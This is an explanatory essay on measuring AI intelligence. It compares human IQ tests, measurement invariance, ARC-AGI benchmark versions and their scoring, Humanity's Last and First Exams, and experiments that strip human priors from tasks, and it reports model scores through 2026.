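TrackingAI made the unpublished set because models might have seen the public puzzles, or discussions of them, in training. In 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on the public items and 116 on the unpublished ones. Memorised answers could explain the 20-point drop, but the unpublished items may simply be harder. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished items, as had the version that received pictures, and Claude 5 Fable had scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). A person who scored 136 would be ahead of about 99% of people. Neither memorised answers nor convenient wording of the puzzles explains GPT-5.6's result, so these models can solve new puzzles of this type better than most people.

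A score like this may not predict a machine's other abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on most of the fourth edition of the Wechsler test, leaving out the subtests that require a pencil. Clinical psychologists marked the answers by the usual rules. The models scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory, but between 50 and 81 on perceptual reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the top mark in Vocabulary and nearly the lowest in Picture Completion, where the test-taker spots what is missing from a picture. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores were 136, 150 and 50. Their average, 112, would suggest a fairly bright person, but each of the three scores is at least 24 points away from it.

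Jagged profiles like this one are the usual objection to giving machines IQ scores. When a website called AI IQ began placing models on the human scale in May 2026, VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) quoted one critic as saying that "AI is far too jagged". But the profile changes quickly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales in two forms, one in words and one in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words and 28% in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% and 69%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. The researchers attribute the weakness with images to a deep limit of the models' architecture, or perhaps to a shortage of visual training material, but their own results suggest that the limit was temporary for algebra. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved only about 80% of the problems that involved completing a visual pattern or finding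 a missing part.

### When the same score means the same thing

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same trait in the same way in both. Suppose that reasoning ability runs from 0 to 10, and that people's marks on a number-series test average 10 + 8 × ability. A person with 74 marks then has an estimated ability of 8. Suppose also that a family of programs has built-in rules for series and hardly needs to reason, so its marks average 70 + 1 × ability. A program with 74 marks has an estimated ability of only 4. Four extra marks also represent half a point of ability in a person but four points in a program.

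Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general form. The score on item *i* is

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*,

where ξ is the trait, α*ᵢ* is the starting level (10 or 70 in the example), λ*ᵢ* is the loading (8 or 1), and ε*ᵢ* is random error. Full invariance requires that test-takers with the same ξ have the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to. A weaker version requires only equal loadings. If pupils who take the series test in a foreign language average 2 + 8 × ability, a teacher can still compare them with one another, but comparing them with native speakers would underestimate their ability by a full point.

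Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers estimate the starting levels and loadings from how answers vary together across many test-takers. Doing this for machines requires a sample of machines, and it is unclear what a fair sample would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many are variants of a few originals. Some researchers instead treat one model as a population by instructing it to play different characters. Sühr and colleagues consider how to choose the sample an open problem.

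The direct tests so far mostly concern personality and attitudes. In 2023 Sühr and other researchers found that models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary together as people's answers do. The models' average scores can still look human because these questionnaires contain items worded in both directions for each trait. A model that agrees both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved ends up near the middle of the scale, where the human average also lies. Sühr and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, in which models' scores did not predict how the models ranked on related practical tasks.

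The evidence for mental abilities is more indirect. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a vocabulary test of 184 words that favours rare words to make it harder. The models did about as well on rare words as on common ones, but they got at least 95% right overall, which leaves little room for a difference. All six models in the Wechsler study got the top mark in Digit Span, a test in which people repeat a string of digits. People find this hard because they have to hold the digits in memory. A language model's input remains available while it answers, so the same item may measure little more than accurate copying. Several later models made no mistakes on a similar task with strings of up to 1,600 items.

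Sühr and colleagues conclude that reading human traits into such scores is an "ontological error". They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests for traits that matter in machines. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) outline one such scheme in *Machine Psychometrics*. It would profile a system by traits such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can sway it.

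The bar exam for lawyers doesn't test whether candidates would invent a court case, because people who know enough law to pass hardly ever do. Language models also passed the exam, and a US judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. The exam had measured the models' legal knowledge well enough, but it was a mistake to assume that they had the other habits of people who pass.

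A model that solves one set of unpublished puzzles will most likely solve the next set of the same type. An argument published by the University of Sydney (2026), that a human test given to AI measures only performance on the test itself, is therefore too strong. A criterion-referenced result, such as 30 correct out of 35, does not depend on invariance. Even Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and they cite evidence that rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test with new items. However, they add that this stability depends on the models having the same training data, a condition that a comparison between a model and a person can never meet.

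### Scoring machines on a list of human abilities

One way to rely less on correlations is to test many abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) do in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from correlations among people's test scores. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

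GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. This breakdown is much more informative than an IQ because a reader can see which abilities earned points and which are missing.

The total score is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and different weights would give a different percentage. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be like a person with amnesia. Psychologists identified the ten areas by studying how people differ, so an ability that all healthy adults share equally would not show up as an area, even though machines might lack it. Whether machines' scores fall into the same ten groups is a separate statistical question. Each area is also tested with only a sample of items,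 so untested abilities within it must still be inferred from tested ones.

### The case for equal standards

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They note that we judge other people's intelligence by their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They think we should judge machines the same way, and that language models have already provided more evidence than we demand from any individual person.

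They defend the equal standard against several objections. They argue that needing far more examples than children do doesn't count against models, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one. Models make things up, but they point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Nor do they think intelligence requires a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Their defence resembles Buckner's complaint about animal research, that sceptics hold other minds to a standard people often fail to meet.

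The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that we don't judge intelligence by behaviour alone. An enormous table listing a reply to every possible message could produce a perfect conversation without any intelligence. We also know that other people have human brains, and this rightly affects what we conclude from their behaviour. He compares it to recognising fruit in a grocery shop, where a quick glance is normally enough but wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard on convincing imitations. On the argument about bodies, another commenter, Daniel Story, thought it strange to dismiss the requirement to move about as a bias towards humans, since the definition refers to the tasks people can do and some of those involve moving about.

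Maudlin wants to know whether the machine produces its answers in a way that resembles ours. Measurement invariance concerns the narrower question of what a given performance lets us predict. The *Nature* argument partly succeeds on that question, because its evidence comes from a great many tasks, some at expert level, rather than from one short test. If a model has done a task well under varied conditions, we don't need correlations among people to conclude that it can do that task. The invariance objection therefore matters less as researchers directly test more of the tasks covered by the definition's "almost all".

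The objection still applies to the claim that machines have met a higher standard of evidence than people. We can accept weak evidence from a person because we already know a great deal about people. After a ten-minute chat with a stranger, we can safely assume she will remember some of it tomorrow, even though the chat didn't test her memory. GPT-5 could have held the same conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing long-term memories. It is fair to require the same abilities of people and machines, but a machine has to demonstrate more of them one by one.

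## Puzzles selected by what people find easy or machines find hard

If a machine has to demonstrate its abilities one by one, the result depends on which abilities the examiner tests. Suppose an examiner has a pool of 100 items. A person solves 70 of them, a machine solves a different 70, and at least one of the two solves every item. Both then solve 40 items, the person alone solves 30, and the machine alone solves 30. The examiner could build five tests from this pool:

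| Items the examiner keeps | Number | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Those the person solves | 70 | 100% | 57% |
| Those the machine fails | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Those the machine solves | 70 | 57% | 100% |
| Those the person fails | 30 | 0% | 100% |

The marking is accurate in all five rows. An examiner who wants a challenging test for machines will probably remove the puzzles the machine can already solve, which produces the third row. The person then scores 100% and the machine 0%, although they score equally on the whole pool.

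A test like this can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a second machine also solves 70 of the 100 items, but its failures are unrelated to the first machine's. It will solve about 70% of the 30 items that the first machine failed. Anyone who saw only the scores on those 30 items would think machines had improved from 0% to 70%, even though the two machines did equally well on the full 100. Real models learn from much the same data and often fail on the same items, so the false gain would be smaller.

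### Chollet's definition and the first ARC

The best-known test of this kind began with a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy skill. They can build knowledge of the task into the system or give it unlimited practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a stated range of tasks of

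difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it learned from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Suppose two learners with priors of 2 master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 10. One that needs 3 units of experience scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2, and one that needs 18 scores 10/(2 + 18) = 0.5. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

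His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is meant to give every test-taker the same priors. It draws on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a few basic ideas that children have very early. These include the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that one can count things and compare their shapes. The tasks require no language and no facts about the world.

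Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI tasks. Each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. If the new grid contains a blue shape of seven cells, a red one of four and a green one of two, the correct answer is a grid with only the blue shape.

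Most people see the three shapes immediately. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 places apart. The model has to infer that the two cells touch before it can compare the sizes of the shapes.

### How people came to score 100%

Chollet wrote the first version's tasks himself, using his own judgement of what people could solve. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the 800 public tasks to about 1,700 people. Nearly every task was solved by at least one person, but the average score was 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder evaluation tasks.

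The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that now runs the tests, tried out tasks for version 2, released in 2025, on more than 400 members of the public. It kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions.

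The foundation can therefore say that people solve 100% of the tasks, but for version 2 its selection rule guaranteed this figure before any machine took the test. The figure also combines the successes of many people. The average person in the version 2 study solved only about 60% of the tasks they attempted, so a machine that scores 80% does worse than the human panel as a whole but better than its average member.

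The foundation selects against machines as well. According to its technical report on the 2025 competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version of the benchmark is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". When models catch up, the foundation designs a new version. A large human lead at launch is therefore a sign that the designers found such tasks. It can't show how common these tasks are among everything people and machines do.

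### Versions 1 and 2

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the three versions, reports that machine scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5%. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, passed 75%. ARC Prize (2025) credits its benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of such systems. This is a good argument for the test, because it was sensitive to whatever the new models had gained, whereas scores had barely moved in the preceding years as language models grew enormously.

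Version 2 combined several rules in a single task, and machines did badly again. The winning competition entry of 2025 scored 24.03% and cost about $0.20 per task. The best scores on both versions now have little room left to rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in December four teams passed 85% in the version 2 competition, which unlocked its grand prize, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

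### Version 3

Each game in version 3 appears on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI system on the games, lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 reserved for the competition. The public games have 183 levels, or about seven each.

The benchmark gives a machine a score of (*h*/*a*)² for completing a level, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the machine takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives the example of a machine that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10, and so scores 1%. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring counts only actions, so a machine can think for any length of time between them without losing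 points.

This makes the percentages easy to misread. A machine that completed every level but took about three and a half times as many actions as the human would score about 8%. Yet when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten.

A machine's score also depends on which human it is compared with. The paper uses what it calls the "upper-median" human action count and lets a machine score up to 115% on a level where it uses fewer actions. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that the ceiling was 100%. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions on some level and a more typical player needs 15. A machine that takes 20 scores 25% against the first and 56% against the second.

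Scores rose from almost nothing within nine months. They also depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what the model can remember between actions:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness or settings suited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
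| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's settings kept it and summarised older material when it grew too long. This is the interface problem again, since a person who forgot the reason for every move would also play badly.

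Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if every customer can use them and the developer reports them. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, and an earlier experiment supports that decision. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is stronger evidence than the human lead in March was, because the designers had picked games that suited people and gave machines trouble.

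Claude Opus 5's improvement on ARC may partly reflect training on similar puzzles, since developers knew the format by the summer. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning, whom The Decoder cites, says this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

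GPT-6 Astra's official runs cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9%, or about $475 and $342 per game over 55 games. On the standard harness, more reasoning made the runs cheaper. At medium effort the model scored 38.6%, and its run cost more, $48,090, because it took more actions, each requiring another model call.

In December 2026 the foundation still had not awarded the $700,000 grand prize for version 3, but according to Faisal it is developing a fourth version for early 2027. The new version will test whether machines can create genuinely new ideas. Most people don't find that easy, so the foundation may have to drop its original requirement that tasks be easy for people. Chollet has said that we will know general AI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version is an attempt to find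 out whether such tasks still exist.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions that almost nobody finds easy, covering more than 100 subjects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI asked specialists around the world for hard questions with short, checkable answers. One question is about the identity of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, and another is about the forces on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rod.

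The organisers gave every submission to leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 stumped the models. Experts then reduced these to the final 2,500. The models as a group had therefore correctly answered roughly four fifths of the questions the specialists first tried. At the launch in January 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Chatbots were then scoring above 90% on popular tests, according to the University of Sydney.

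The scores were low because the organisers had used some of the models to filter out questions they could answer. If models always gave the same answers, those models would have scored close to zero on the remaining questions. They scored a little higher partly because a model's answer can vary from one try to the next. The 8.3% shows that specialists could still find thousands of questions that the models got wrong, but it is very weak evidence of how the models would do on a typical expert question.

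The organisers expected scores to rise quickly and thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. By 12 February 2026 the highest score was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think. Part of the rise probably comes from the effect in the opening example, since the organisers did not filter the questions against later models. But the rise is too large for different blind spots alone to explain, and a model also has to know a great deal to answer nearly half the questions.

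Live Science reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. This is another panel figure, because no one person is an expert in 100 subjects. A classicist who took the whole exam would probably do much worse than the model that scored 48.4%, but would still be a better guide to some of the Greek questions.

Rejecting every question that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with a wrong official answer. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They "fail" all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. Faulty questions now make up 50 of the remaining 240, or 21%, up from 5%. Expert reviewers can remove some of them, but they have to recognise errors in questions that few people can answer.

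The real exam has this problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would be marked wrong on those 16. Phan and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of the answers in chemistry and biology are likely wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited and concluded that they substantially understate what models can do. The highest score anyone could get on such a test may be well below 100%.

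### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of the opposite kind of question. They started with widely shared social media posts in which a leading model made an elementary mistake, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. For one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a picture. For another, it must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

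Each group of four related questions started from a question that had passed two filters. First, at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Second, it had to be simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd, a requirement Kelly and colleagues call "Shock Value". The finished test has 544 questions.

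Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They then measured how often each model got every variant in a group right on every try. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. The gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, so some of the weaker ones were very unreliable.

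Both exams consist of questions that models had failed, yet the best first scores were about 8% on the Last Exam and 98% on the First Exam. The filters explain much of the difference. The Last Exam included only questions that the leading models had failed. A question could qualify for the First Exam if just one of five models answered it wrongly once, and the five included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The models had also improved between the filtering in May and June and the publication in November.

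The consistency result is useful to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but it can't show that machines are less reliable than people without a human comparison. A test-taker who slips at random on 3% of questions gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also slip, particularly when counting or reading colours off a sign. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete", which is a lower standard than getting every variant right on every try. Requiring perfect consistency from machines alone would repeat the mistake that Buckner described in animal research.

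Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on questions about text or symbols. The share depends on how many picture questions the test contains. The small benefit from extra reasoning is more informative, because it suggests that the models often misread the picture in the first place. The test can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, since its questions were chosen because failing them would be surprising. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in more everyday questions that current models get wrong, so future versions will have the same slant.

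Nobody has put comparable effort into a test of what machines find easy and people find hard, though one would be simple to write. Several models can repeat a list of 1,600 items without a mistake, and a few hundred questions like that would make every person look severely impaired.

### Whether a test has to be built around people

Chollet gives a principled defence of building a test around people. Every learner starts with some assumptions, and no learner does well at every possible task. Hibbard similarly showed that all agents tie when every environment of a given size has equal weight. A fair comparison of learning must therefore account for what each learner knew at the start, which requires a list of priors. Chollet thinks the list should be the human one because people are our only example of general intelligence and the tasks we care about are human tasks. On this view, a test presented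 as free of any human point of view still rests on unstated assumptions.

The first half of this argument is convincing. A reader who knows which priors ARC assumes can judge whether a machine failed because it lacked them, which is impossible with an IQ test whose unstated priors include years of English. The second half doesn't follow, because a designer could state a different list, such as the priors of an animal that finds its way by smell, and compare learners on tasks that suit those priors. Stating the priors also doesn't give them to a learner that lacks them. A child has spent years watching objects move before she sees her first ARC grid, while a language model may know objects mainly from text.

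Hernández-Orallo argues that any benchmark whose difficulty is calibrated against people or current AI either becomes circular or soon saturates. He adds that the test doesn't use the formal theory behind ARC, because people designed most of the tasks by hand and human performance sets their difficulty. On this account, a high ARC score measures how closely a machine's results resemble ours.

That is hardly an objection given ARC's stated purpose. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so a test of it should use people as the standard. The objection does succeed against the broader claim that a low score shows a machine has little intelligence of any kind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that we lack adequate methods to measure. Quanta Magazine's *Are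 We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she wants to adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Researchers can test how much a score depends on shared assumptions by removing the human priors from a task and seeing who still succeeds.

A high score can also mislead. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in version 1. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and given the model many altered copies of the practice tasks. By Chollet's definition, the layout counts as priors and the practice as experience. Both lower the model's intelligence for a given level of skill, but the leaderboard percentage isn't adjusted for either.

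## Tests that remove human-chosen material

People begin a new video game already knowing that keys open doors, ladders are for climbing and spikes hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a game so that players could no longer rely on what they knew. The player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, let each person play only once, and told them nothing about the goal.

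| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
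| Plain blocks stand among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The decoy blocks did even more harm, because players could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. Knowing that something is an object therefore seems to help more than knowing what the object is. Dubey and colleagues note that babies also acquire the more helpful ability first. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

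So many people gave up on the version without visual clues that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The slowest players were probably the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute figure may understate how hard it was. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Most of these changes barely affected the learning algorithm. Dubey and colleagues tested one that explores out of a programmed form of curiosity, using a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for it. Hiding the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the places where one can stand did not significantly change the number of steps it needed. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many steps. The researchers think this is because its neural network has a built-in assumption that a visual pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.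 The algorithm also started with a prior, though a much smaller one than people have.

People keep an advantage over the algorithm even without the familiar pictures. In the simplest game of the study, people needed about 3,000 inputs and just under a minute, while the algorithm needed about 4 million inputs. At that pace, the 20 minutes people played without the visual clues amount to roughly 60,000 inputs, so they still learned a larger game from far less experience than the algorithm needed for the simplest one. They still knew, for instance, that games have goals and that the left arrow usually moves a figure left. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

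Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward as they did.

### People and Q-learning on the same exercises

Masking removes some of the content from a game that people designed. A more radical approach is to have a computer generate the tasks from a mathematical rule. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) did this in *Comparing humans and AI agents* and gave the same exercises to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

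Each exercise has three to nine cells, and the player's actions lead from one cell to another. Two other characters, Good and Evil, also move between the cells, following the same repeating pattern of actions. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a negative one, but the player has to find out which is which. The score is the average reward per step, between −1 and 1, and a player who moves at random scores 0 on average. The computer chooses the connections between cells at random. It also builds the pattern from random actions, with a fixed chance of stopping after each one, so short patterns are the most common.

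Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each did seven exercises totalling 350 steps. Q-learning did the same exercises separately. The people saw coloured squares and clicked on them. The designers chose neutral symbols for the characters, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. Q-learning received a string such as 101|000|010, which lists the characters present in each of three cells.

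The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both did worse on more complex patterns, and the effect was stronger for Q-learning (a correlation of −0.44, against −0.26 for people).

Q-learning and the people got equal scores despite different preparation. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments, whereas the people started without any practice. Insa Cabrera's (2011) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, reports that most participants understood how the exercises worked only about halfway through the test. Some also found the coloured squares distracting and looked for a meaning in them.

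Neither the people nor Q-learning came near the best possible score. In an eight-cell environment run for 10,000 steps, a hand-written rule that follows Good when it is within reach and otherwise avoids Evil averaged about 0.5, and Q-learning eventually reached about 0.63. The short test therefore mostly measured what a player could work out in the first few minutes.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave several explanations for the result. They had simplified the original design, the sample was small, and people, unlike Q-learning, cannot forget one exercise before starting the next. They mainly blamed the rule for generating environments, which makes simple patterns very common and produces complex patterns that are only long lists of moves. Good and Evil never react to the player, so a player cannot persuade, cooperate or set a trap. The researchers wanted future tests to include more environments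 where players can build on earlier knowledge and interact with others.

### Whether people have to come out ahead

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly" because people had not clearly outscored the algorithm. They did not dispute its universality, since it had worked with both kinds of test-taker. Insa Cabrera openly assumes, without testing it, that people are far superior to the algorithm, and one aim of the experiment was to see whether the scores matched this expected difference in intelligence.

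Checking a new instrument against a familiar case is normal. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out, people built thermometers before they knew exactly what temperature was. An early thermometer that gave the same reading in snow and in boiling water would have been useless, whatever theory its maker had followed. Plenty of evidence apart from this test also shows that people can do more than Q-learning, including the fact that they could read the instructions.

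The designers' proposals for repairing the test bring back the human standard. Insa Cabrera lists abilities that may explain the success of our species, such as recognising that a new problem resembles an old one, finding a workable strategy in a few attempts and cooperating. He argues that an intelligence test should contain environments where these abilities are useful. That may well make a better test, but if designers keep adjusting the environments until people win, their win is no longer evidence that people are more intelligent, because the designers would have rejected any other result.

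They could avoid some of this circularity by choosing the new environments before testing any people. They could also check the test on programs whose ranking is known in advance. The prototype passes such a check. In the eight-cell environment, random moves averaged 0, the rule that follows Good averaged 0.5, and a program that could see where Good would go next averaged 0.83.

It is also possible that the test was sound. Legg and Hutter had suspected that people might not score very high in simple environments made of arbitrary symbols, and this is roughly what happened. Anyone who accepts their definition of intelligence can accept the result. Rejecting the test on the grounds that any sound measure must place people well above Q-learning makes human superiority part of the definition rather than a finding.

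### The C-test and Levin's Kt

An older test avoids this problem by grading each item's difficulty mathematically. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado created the C-test (C for "comprehension") in 1998. Each item is a series of letters that the test-taker has to continue. A short program in a very simple computer language generates the series and determines its difficulty.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a series, would be a natural measure of difficulty, but nobody can compute it. The C-test instead uses a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, called Kt, which also counts running time:

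Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of [length of *p* in bits + log₂(steps that *p* takes)],

where *p* is any program that produces *x*. Suppose one program for a series has 10 bits and takes 1,024 steps, and another has 14 bits and takes 16 steps. The first has a total of 10 + 10 = 20 and the second has 14 + 4 = 18. The shorter program would determine the Kolmogorov complexity, but the faster one determines Kt.

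The formula comes from a search in which a solver with no idea where to begin tries every possible program. There are 2^14 programs of 14 bits, and running each for 16 steps takes 2^14 × 16 = 2^18 steps. Kt is the logarithm of this work, so each additional bit doubles the search. Counting the time also makes the measure computable. Once we have found a program with a total of 20, we can stop any other program after 2^20 steps, because its running time alone would give it a total of at least 20.

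The C-test also requires that each item have only one defensible continuation. Anyone who has argued with the answer key of an IQ test will see why. Consider the series a, b, b, c, c, which the C-test rejects:

| Rule | First eight letters |
|---|---|
| Write the first letter once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on | a b b c c **c** d d |
| Write a once, then every later letter twice | a b b c c **d** d e |

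Both rules fit the five letters, and their programs are about equally long, so neither c nor d is the single correct answer. A sixth letter would decide between the rules. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b. Complicated rules that give another answer always exist, like the long formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, but they don't disqualify an item if they are much longer than the simplest rule.

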